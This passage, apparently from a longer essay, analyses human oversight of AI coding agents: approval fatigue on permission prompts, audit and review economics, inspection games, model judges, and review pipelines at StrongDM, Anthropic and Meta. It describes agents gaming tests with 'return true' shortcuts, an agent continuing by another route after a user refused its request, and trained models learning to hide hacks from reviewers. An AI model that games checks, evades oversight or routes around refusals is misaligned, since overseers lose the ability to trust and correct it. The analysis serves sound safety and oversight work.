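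Watching for rare faults is hard even for skilled people. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or training them regularly on a simulator. The equivalent for software would be to have reviewers complete some tasks without an agent. This takes time, and Bainbridge thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job.

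Reviewers can also commit to a verdict before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one where people decided before seeing the advice. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Judging first also means doing the work twice. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer. Judging first therefore makes more sense for a sample of the work, or for high-stakes decisions, than for everything.

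### Approving hundreds of requests

Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

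A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

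Anthropic was arguing for this classifier as the product's default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that they are more careful with real production systems. For six of seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems said they approved without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who read code carefully weren't reliably more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

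Such a checkpoint can easily become a formality. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, a developer must read for more than five and a half hours, on average, to find each dangerous command. Approving without reading saves time on every request and almost never does visible harm, so each quick approval makes the next one easier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusing can also seem pointless. One developer interviewed for that study turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

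Many people eventually turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

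Code review faces similar pressure. According to Meta figures reported in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), the amount of code in each change submitted by a person rose by 106% over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends about three times as much code for review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

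In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), a former engineering manager, tried to measure what reviewers miss. Cate had AI agents turn 4,176 past review comments from one team into checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged changes. Of these changes, 92% had one reviewer and 6% had none. The agents found about 700 problems, 71% of which had never come up in review. The typical reviewer raised about a fifth of the problems in the changes they read.

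The misses may not have mattered much. Of the 345 unraised problems that Cate could trace, 20 were in code that somebody later fixed, compared with about 17 expected for similar code without a known problem. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, and it couldn't measure slower harms, such as code becoming harder to change.

One response to this volume is to ask people fewer, better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that combine related actions into one request, or let an agent work freely in an isolated environment and ask only when it needs access to something outside. It may also help to ask about plans rather than individual actions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, but only 3% of individual actions. That doesn't show that they reject the right plans, but a plan at least lets them compare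 what the agent proposes to do with what they want.

### Oversight on paper

Lawmakers often respond to worries about an automated system by requiring a person to oversee it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI risk management framework both treat human oversight as a main safeguard where the stakes are high.

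*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. If so, requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the vendor shift the blame for mistakes to the person who was supposed to catch them. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes a more mundane reason for failure: overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

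The same thing can happen with coding agents. If "python3 setup.py" deletes a customer's data, a company can point out that the developer approved the command, even though the developer couldn't tell from the request what it would do.

Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. It doesn't show that a faulty system would do less harm without a person, and some checkpoints do work. Green accounts for these limits by proposing that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both before the system went into use. A company could fairly cheaply require the same kind of evidence for its own reviewers.

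### Testing and helping reviewers

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant known faults in otherwise good work and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures the detection rate, which can't be worked out from the approval rate. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%.

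Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. Anthropic's experiment avoided part of this problem by changing only the text on the screen, so that nothing dangerous could happen. Choosing which faults to plant is harder. If a team plants only faults it already knows about, it will probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch new exploits, because training reinforces exploits that reviewers miss. Gamed work from the team's own training runs would be a better test.

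Reviewers also do better when they can see what the work does. TiCoder, which shows developers concrete outputs to judge, is the clearest example. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, though this may be because more careful people both inspect changes and review risky actions closely. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether a model had followed its instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 cases in which it had. The study was small and deliberately difficult, but a record of the model's actions would have been a much better basis for judging this.

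A model's explanation of its own work can make review worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half the AI's answers in the study were correct. People accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when they saw points both for and against the answer. Questioning the model isn't a reliable substitute, because it may respond as if it had been told it was wrong and abandon a correct answer, according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*.

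A separate AI critic can argue against the work under review. In Cate's audit, people alone raised 43% of the problems that called for judgement, and people and AI review bots together raised 75%. The real benefit may be smaller, because the agents that identified the problems could see what reviewers had said. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have tested few such aids on errors that mislead people, the kind a heavily trained producer is most likely to make. A critic that shares the producer's blind spots may make a reviewer more confident in bad work.

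### When an approval means something

An approval is informative only if the reviewer is less likely to approve bad work than good work. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If a reviewer approves 97% of safe requests and 86% of dangerous ones, roughly the rates in Anthropic's figures, then about one approved request in 1,100 is still dangerous. A reviewer who approved only 20% of the dangerous requests would lower that to about one in 4,800.

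People add even less as a second check after the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. They approved the other 110, or 95%, which is close to ordinary users' overall approval rate. The comparison is rough because it mixes paid testers with real users, but approval under those conditions is little more than a formality.

The engineer who opened the key-value store's code after a surprising speed-up added information because they knew what a store is for and looked at something the benchmark hadn't measured. But information also has to affect the decision, and the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no power to stop it.

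## How much human review to buy, and where to spend it

Even a reviewer who catches most bad work can cost more than the damage they prevent. Reviewing an item pays when

share of items that are bad × detection rate × loss > cost of the review.

A test with planted faults measures the detection rate, and the loss is the damage a bad item does if it gets through. Bad items include both gamed work and honest mistakes.

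Suppose, using invented figures, that agents at a company write 1,000 changes a day, of which ten (1%) are bad. Reviewers recognise a bad change 70% of the time, a bad change that gets through costs $5,000, and a review costs $40. Each review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $35 in losses, so reviewing everything costs the company $5,000 a day more than reviewing nothing.

The answer changes easily, because reviewing everything pays for itself once more than about 1.14% of changes are bad. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of the changes that reached production at Prime Video led to incidents recorded in company reports. At that rate, the same review would return $175. But the paper traced those incidents back to code reviews, so people had presumably looked at many of the changes already, and a second review of the same kind might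 catch far fewer than 70% of the bad ones.

Cheaper reviews help only if they stay accurate. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents turn raw logs into evidence a person can absorb quickly. If that cut the cost to $30 per review, the company could profitably review everything. But if the condensed evidence also lowered the detection rate to 0.5, the return per review would drop to $25 and full review would lose money again.

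### Reviewing the riskiest changes

A company can do much better by predicting which changes are likely to be bad. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. In the paper's example, engineers tune the model to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

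With a classifier that good, six of the invented company's ten bad changes would be among the 100 rated riskiest. Reviewing one of those 100 returns 0.06 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $210 on average. The other 900 changes contain four bad ones, so reviewing one of the 900 returns about $16.

| Plan | Reviews a day | Bad changes that get through | Cost of reviews plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | $50,000 |
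| Review everything | 1,000 | 3 | $55,000 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | 100 | 5.8 | $33,000 |
| Riskiest tenth, plus a random 5% of the rest | 145 | 5.7 | $34,100 |

Classifiers vary a lot in how well they rank changes by risk. An earlier regression model at Meta captured 27.9% of severe faults by holding back the riskiest 10% of changes and 84.6% by holding back the riskiest half, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024). If those rates applied to the invented company, each review would return about $98 in the riskiest tenth, $50 in the next four tenths and $11 in the safer half. The company should then review 500 changes a day instead of 100, at a total cost of about $40,400. So a worse classifier can be a reason to buy more review. On a public dataset, the open-source tool in *DRS-OSS* (2025) placed 86.4% of risky commits in its riskiest 30%.

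The ranking should also account for how much a fault would cost. If a change to the payment system has a 0.5% chance of being faulty, and the fault would cost $100,000, reviewing it returns $350, more than reviewing the average change in the riskiest tenth. A few changes like this can go unnoticed when the average loss is $5,000.

### Why the low-risk group still needs random audits

On these figures, each review in the low-risk group loses about $24. But if those reviews stop altogether, a producer selected for passing checks will shift its gaming to that group.

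Suppose the producer repeats each kind of exploit in proportion to how often it got through last time. In the first round, six of the ten exploits land in the riskiest tenth, where reviewers let 30% through, and four land in the low-risk group, where all of them get through. The low-risk group therefore supplies 69% of the surviving exploits after the first round, 88% after the second and 96% after the third. The classifier has now lost nearly all its value, even though it hasn't changed. If the producer still makes ten exploits a day, a review in the riskiest tenth returns about $14 and one in the low-risk group about $37, both less than a review costs.

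*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that routing by risk can also let a dangerous change skip rigorous review entirely if it is labelled low-risk. It suggests a separate stage to check the routing decisions. A random audit checks them without relying on the classifier's output.

The audit rate is the share of items that a person examines. A random 5% audit of the low-risk group would catch only about one bad change a week, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many bad changes the group contains. Each bad change found represents 20 in the whole group, or about 29 after allowing for a detection rate of 0.7. Items picked because they looked odd can't be used for that estimate.

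A small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of changes are bad, a team needs 299 perfect checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. If reviewers catch only 80% of bad changes, it needs about 373. In the invented company's low-risk group, where bad changes are rarer and reviewers miss 30% of them, it needs about 960, or three weeks of auditing 45 changes a day. Noticing the shift described above takes even longer. The audits would find about four bad changes per 30 days before the shift and ten per 30 days after it, and a team could easily attribute a smaller rise to chance.

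Auditors have more than one chance to catch a fault that persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls in each audit and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three. This calculation assumes that the audits are independent. If auditors can never recognise a fifth of deficiencies, repeated audits will catch at most 80% of them.

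### Audits as a deterrent

The audits described so far only remove bad work. If their results also affect what the producer earns, they can make gaming a losing strategy. Economists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited capacity faces someone who may break the rules.

Suppose honest work earns a producer 0.6 on average, because it sometimes fails, while an exploit earns 1 if nobody notices and −1 if a reviewer catches it. If the company audits a fraction *a* of the work and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of the exploits they audit, an exploit earns 1 − 2*ad* on average, which is less than honest work earns when *ad* exceeds 0.2. At a detection rate of 0.8, the company has to audit more than 25% of the work to make exploits earn less than honest work. At 0.4 it has to audit more than 50%, and below 0.2 even auditing everything isn't enough. Only 13.6% of the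 testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused the dangerous command, so by this arithmetic reviewers like them wouldn't deter exploits even if they audited everything.

A larger penalty lowers the threshold. If a caught exploit earned −3, an audit rate of 12.5% would suffice at a detection rate of 0.8. For a language model, though, audits and penalties work only if the verdict feeds back into training or into the choice of which model to use, because a model whose weights never change doesn't learn from being caught.

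The pattern of audits matters as well as the rate. In the classical game that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count them to learn when none remain. Similarly, a team that uses all 50 of its daily audits by noon has none left for the afternoon. The paper also shows that an inspector gains from being able to commit to an inspection plan in advance. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who can check only one of several targets and chooses it at random, with different probabilities for different targets. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the best target. Audits meant to deter should therefore be more frequent where an exploit would benefit the producer most, which may not be where past faults were most common.

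Commitment matters because successful deterrence removes the reason to keep looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with two AI systems, a solver that does the work and an auditor that decides whether to check it. At the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour,

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

share of good work = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

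Ω is the extra reward the solver gets from misbehaving, r_A is its reward for good work, and r_M is its reward after being caught and penalised. The auditor earns r_catch for each catch and loses r_audit for each check and r_fp for each false alarm. The example above has Ω = 0.4 and r_A − r_M = 2, which gives an audit rate of 20% if every audit detects the truth.

Doubling the gap between r_A and r_M halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good work unchanged, because the solver's rewards don't appear in the second formula. If the auditor gains 5 for a catch and loses 1 for each check and each false alarm, that share is 67% however harsh the penalty. Increasing the reward for a catch to 11 raises it to 83%. A human reviewer who hasn't found anything for months has the same incentive to stop looking. A company can avoid this problem by fixing the audit rate in advance and paying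 reviewers to audit, whether or not they find anything.

The two systems generally don't settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training. They tested this on a small coding model that could write a program or decline, while a second model wrote a test meant to expose a bug. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6% with adaptive rewards, and stayed near 60% with fixed ones. Each method had only one training run. On a separate benchmark, the adaptive version also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall than one of the fixed versions. No people took part, so the experiment is better evidence for changing rewards during training than for any particular rate of human audit.

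### When training lowers the detection rate

A producer can avoid penalties by gaming less or by gaming in ways reviewers don't notice, and the reward is the same for both. Suppose half of all exploits are obvious, with a detection rate of 0.95, and half are subtle, with a rate of 0.45, so the overall rate is 0.7. If reviewers examine everything and the producer repeats only what got through, obvious exploits drop to 8% of the total after one round, and the overall detection rate falls to 0.49 even though the reviewers are as good as before. The audit rate needed for deterrence then rises from 29% to 41%, and the return on a review of the riskiest tenth falls from $210 to about $148.

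In Google's small training run, penalties made a model stop mentioning its hacks, with much the same result for people who read its reasoning.

This creates a conflict between using audits to deter gaming and using them for measurement. An audit deters gaming only if its verdict affects the reward, but the producer learns from each such verdict what reviewers catch. One compromise is to use some audits for penalties and keep the rest purely for measurement, as with a held-out check. A team should also repeat the planted-fault test after each long stretch of training.

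### How many human labels a model judge can save

Measurement takes a lot of labels. The standard way to get most of them from a model judge is to combine its labels with a few from people. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 that people also grade, the judge approves 82% and people approve 74%. The judge's approval rate is 8 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 72%.

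Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much any unbiased correction of this kind can save when the sample is random and verdicts are yes or no. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. At a correlation of 0.6 this is about 1.56, so 640 labels do the work of 1,000. Their main theorem says that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task (provided the judge does at least as well as a coin flip). A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can therefore at most halve the number of human labels, however many verdicts it produces.

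In experiments on two benchmarks, the savings mostly stayed under this limit, often well under it. The clear exception was when a strong judge graded a much weaker model. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes or no increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge.

High agreement with people doesn't make an uncorrected judge's scores reliable either. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. In the worst case, it ranks models backwards. This happens when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

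The limit matters a great deal in the review of production work. In the invented company, 99% of changes are good, so the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people on 99% of changes or fewer. The risk classifier, used as a judge, has a ρ² of about 0.03 and would reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the share of bad changes by about 3%. The same classifier cut the company's total costs by a third when it was used to choose which changes people reviewed, so a tool that is nearly useless for counting bad changes can still be very good at finding them.

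The theorem has limits, which Dorner and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes uniform sampling. If the company put about 28% of its audits into the riskiest tenth and weighted the results accordingly, it would need about 29% fewer labels for the same precision. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks that are much easier to check than to do. On those, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make a set of labels as informative as one up to four times as large. And the result isn't specifically about people, since it applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers standing in for experts.

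### Which items people should label

In 2024, Lester James Miranda and colleagues trained a router to decide whether a person or a language model should label each comparison between answers. Reward models trained on the resulting mix of labels did better than those trained on labels from either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern.

There is good reason to distrust the simpler rule of sending people the items on which the judge reports low confidence. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026), who works at the evaluation company Composo, had a recent OpenAI model predict the results of rolling 500 loaded dice from written descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when a description contained no information, but 15 when the description was detailed enough to make its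 predictions almost perfect. Sending people the items with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing at random.

The judge may also be uncertain either because it can't yet predict what experts would say or because the experts really disagree, and more labels can resolve only the first kind of uncertainty. Lail separated the two kinds on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the items went to people, choosing those with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. But simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so most teams should probably start with that.

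Lail aims to predict what a group of experts would say. When the decision is whether to ship, disagreement among experts can be the best reason to involve a person, because someone with authority over the product has to settle the disagreement.

Teams also need to decide when to stop paying for labels. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fee. If the agent weighs the fee against the value of one look at a time, it stops too soon, because a single result rarely changes which option seems best. The paper's rule instead estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's mind, and compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. Similarly, reviews that couldn't change any decision aren't worth buying. If changing a team's mind about a model would take 50 reviews at $40 each,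 the team should compare $2,000 with the likely cost of choosing the wrong model.

In the simplest version of this problem, the best plan is to review for a while and then stop permanently. That plan depends on each option's rewards keeping the same distribution, which they don't when the producer learns from verdicts. A long clean record justifies auditing such a producer less often, but it never justifies stopping audits entirely.

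### Cascades and when to ask a person

Krentsel and colleagues propose arranging evaluators in a cascade, from cheap and rough to expensive and realistic. For the key-value store, the stages might be a mathematical model of its queues, a simulated workload, a replay of recorded production traffic and a release to a small share of users. Suppose that, per candidate, a simulation costs $1, a replay costs $20 and a realistic trial costs $500. If simulation cuts 1,000 candidates to 100 and replay cuts those to ten, the cascade costs $8,000, while giving all 1,000 a realistic trial would cost $500,000.

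A cascade also concentrates exploits. If ten of the 1,000 candidates are exploits that always pass the simulation, they rise from 1% of candidates to 10% of survivors. This makes later human review more valuable: at the earlier loss and detection rate, each review of a survivor would return $350. It also means that a detection rate measured on ordinary work may overstate how often reviewers catch the exploits that reach them. Krentsel and colleagues list two unsolved problems with cascades: ensuring that passing one stage predicts passing the next, even as the real world changes, and choosing which evaluator to run next.

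They suggest two signals that an agent should ask a person. The first appears before release, when an agent searches for cases where reasonable readings of the requirements lead to different behaviour. An agent told to refund "recent orders" might ask about one that is 31 days old. The second appears in use, when the system meets a case that earlier human decisions don't cover, such as the first four-figure refund. Neither signal depends on how sure the agent says it is, which is an advantage given Lail's results.

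If nobody is available to answer, they would limit the agent to actions it can undo, such as work in an isolated copy of the system, and require explicit approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. These are proposals, and Krentsel and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare human-driven, fully automated and mixed workflows on speed, cost and assurance. Until such results exist, stopping at the first large refund looks sensible mainly because it interrupts somebody once for a new kind of case instead of once for every refund.

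### Costs and benefits the model leaves out

In the cost model, reviews are instant, and Krueger and colleagues likewise assume that a reward arrives without delay. In practice, submissions wait for a reviewer. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to verdict is the average length of a review divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If reviews average five minutes, a verdict takes an average of 25 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes at 95%. Adams and colleagues report that some large groups at Meta had thousands of changes waiting. If the average wait cost the invented company $25 a change, reviewing the riskiest tenth would still clearly be worth the money, but reviewing the 400 middling changes that became worth reviewing with the weaker classifier would not.

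Reviewers also reject good work. If they wrongly rejected 10% of good changes and each rejection wasted $200, this would add nearly $20 to the average cost of a review. It would also weaken deterrence, because honest work would sometimes be penalized. If reviewers marked 10% of audited honest work as gamed, the audit rate needed to deter gaming would rise from 25% to 28% at a detection rate of 0.8, and from 50% to about 63% at a detection rate of 0.4. Doing more reviews therefore only partly makes up for inaccurate reviewers.

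The largest omitted factor probably favours review. When somebody catches an exploit and writes a test for it, they prevent later losses as well as the first. If each catch prevented two more bad changes, it would be worth $15,000 instead of $5,000, and reviewing an average change would return $105. Even reviewing a change in the low-risk group would return about $47, slightly more than it costs.

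Reviewers also learn from the work. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary changes gives them some of the routine practice that Bainbridge's operators lost, and a sense of what normal work looks like. The 5% audit in the invented company costs a net $1,100 a day before counting these benefits.

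## Code review with few or no human readers

The invented company did best when people read only its riskiest changes. In 2026, three real software teams described how they had reduced the amount of code people read, and one had people read none.

| | StrongDM's software factory | Anthropic's Claude Code team | Meta's RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces the reader | Simulated users, with a model grading the results | Tests, AI reviewers and a risk classifier | Eligibility rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer |
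| Where people remain | Writing specifications and scenarios, watching scores | Riskier changes, a few protected parts of the code, watching releases | Every change that fails a check |
| What the team measures | Share of simulated runs that would satisfy a user | Human time, reverts and incidents | Reverts, incidents and time to merge |
| What could go wrong unseen | Mistakes that the product and the simulation share | Bugs that every copy of Claude overlooks | Faults that never cause a revert or an incident |

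### Simulated users at StrongDM

StrongDM's AI team builds software that controls who can use which online services inside a company, so a bug can give the wrong person access to private files. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) finds it startling that the team builds such a product from AI code nobody has reviewed.

Another reason McCarthy gives for giving up ordinary tests, besides the "return true" shortcuts, is that they are too rigid. Much of the product contains language models, and a test that expects one exact output will fail an acceptable answer that is worded differently.

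The scenarios that replaced the tests produce a satisfaction score, the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Suppose agents run 500 scenarios 20 times each and a model judge approves 9,900 of the 10,000 runs, for a score of 99%. The 100 failures could be scattered across many scenarios, or they could all come from five scenarios that fail every time. If one of those five is removing a former employee's access, the result is terrible despite the 99% score, so somebody has to check which runs failed.

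To run scenarios at this volume, the team built copies of six services its product connects to, including Slack and the login manager Okta. The copies have no usage limits, so agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour. Agents can also test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. As Willison understood it, the team gave a coding agent each service's public documentation and had it build an imitation. The team aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries developers use to connect to the real service.

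Those libraries are a useful check because they have to work with the real service. But the model gap remains wherever a copy differs from its original. Suppose a service's documentation implies that removing a user takes effect at once, when it takes a minute. If two agents use that documentation, one to write the product and the other to write the copy, both will make the same mistake. Every scenario will pass, but a dismissed employee will keep access for a minute. Stanford Law School makes a similar objection to the model judge, which may miss the same errors as the agents whose work it grades.

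Willison likens the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective. The comparison holds best at the start, because agents ran the scenarios constantly while they built the software, and a held-out check becomes less reliable as developers use its results to guide their work.

The evidence so far mainly shows that the method produces working software quickly. Willison saw working demos three months after three people started the team. StrongDM has also released a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversation histories. But McCarthy gives no figures for bugs, reverts or incidents, and doesn't compare satisfaction scores with what customers later experienced. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how well a high score predicts customers' experience.

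The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. At the invented company's price of $40 a review, $1,000 would buy 25 human reviews a day, although StrongDM's spending also covers writing the code.

### Claude reviewing Claude

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows human review but tries to use as little as it safely can. Wang (2026) says in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts (undoing merged changes) or incidents (failures in use).

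Before anyone else looks at a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review checks for security problems, and any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version first. Anthropic then releases it gradually while engineers watch for problems.

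The voting can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that all the hunting agents missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude, and offers a rough test from personal logs. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of them it found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files.

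These figures probably overstate the problem. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Nobody had Claude review the same changes again for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from having any second review.

Some of Claude's mistakes do seem to recur across attempts, though. When paddo had models redo past changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A reviewer model from another company would probably help, but Kohli's panel of nine models suggests it would add much less than a fully independent opinion.

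The Claude Code team has changed its review process in ways that also affect proxy gaming. According to paddo, one code change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. An agent that revises its code until the reviewer stops objecting is searching for whatever that reviewer accepts, as in best-of-*n* selection, so the limit reduces optimisation pressure as well as cost. The team also turns each past incident into a test of the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. This should help the reviewer catch known kinds of mistake, but the team can't write tests for faults that nobody has noticed.

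People must still approve changes to billing, to the auto-updater and to the files that control automated checks, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These are sensible places to keep people because a billing bug can move money before anyone notices it, the auto-updater delivers the fixes for everything else, and a change to the checks can disable them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team acknowledges that it still lacks one control, and paddo notes that the team ends by asking readers what it has got wrong.

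Wang reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that faster merging did not cause a large increase in obvious failures, but weaker evidence that the new process reviews code better.

Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. In September it merged another 1,000 of the same kind and again reverted 50, but it also merged 1,100 tiny changes and reverted about six of those. The share reverted would fall by 47%, to 2.7%, even though review had not improved and the number of reverts had risen. Such a shift is plausible because agents make small changes quick to produce. Better models could also have lowered the share by writing better code. To separate these explanations, the team would have to compare similar changes under the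 old and new processes in the same months.

### Automatic approval at Meta and PyTorch

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) merges changes without human review if they pass every check, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues describe different rules for changes by engineers and changes by agents.

To qualify for RADAR, an engineer's change must by default be among the 5% that Meta's Diff Risk Score rates safest. The engineer must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group of people who respond when something breaks. RADAR excludes code that falls under US financial-reporting law, open-source code and anything that requires additional reviewers. A language model then reads the change and accepts it only if every part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The engineer can then merge the change immediately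 and have a person read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

Many of the other changes come from RACER, a Meta agent that does routine maintenance by following stored instructions called runbooks. A runbook's changes can be merged without a human reader only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Some runbooks with good records may merge up to 2,000 changes a day.

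This rule can miss bad changes because rejections come from people who read the changes. Once a runbook merges most of its work unread, people have far fewer chances to reject anything, so its clean record after 60 days may consist largely of changes that nobody read. People can still stop a change during a delay before it merges, but only if they look at it.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of Meta's other changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a causal estimate, because RADAR selects changes that look safe. In their example, the Diff Risk Score puts 60% of incident-causing changes in the riskiest tenth. The other nine-tenths would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the riskiest tenth, even before review. RADAR selects more strictly than that, so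 selection could explain much of the difference.

The ratios may also be somewhat too favourable, because they count every change reviewed, including those that never merged and so could not be reverted. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes RADAR merged, and Meta's figures for other changes cover only merged ones, the ratios would be about 1/2 for reverts and 1/31 for incidents.

Meta could measure what human readers add by sending them a random half of the eligible changes, but incidents might be too rare to show a difference. Suppose Meta's other changes cause one incident per 1,000. At a fiftieth of that rate, 331,720 changes would cause about seven. If readers prevented half of the incidents in their group, we would expect about 1.7 incidents with readers and 3.3 without. Random variation could easily hide that difference. Reverts are probably more common, so they would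 be a better outcome to measure.

Adams and colleagues also report that Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making outcomes worse. But their revert and incident figures cover the whole rollout, so the higher-risk changes added later could have done worse without changing the totals much. Experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This judgement supports RADAR more directly than the one-in-fifty ratio does, though the experts worked at Meta and knew that each change had caused an incident.

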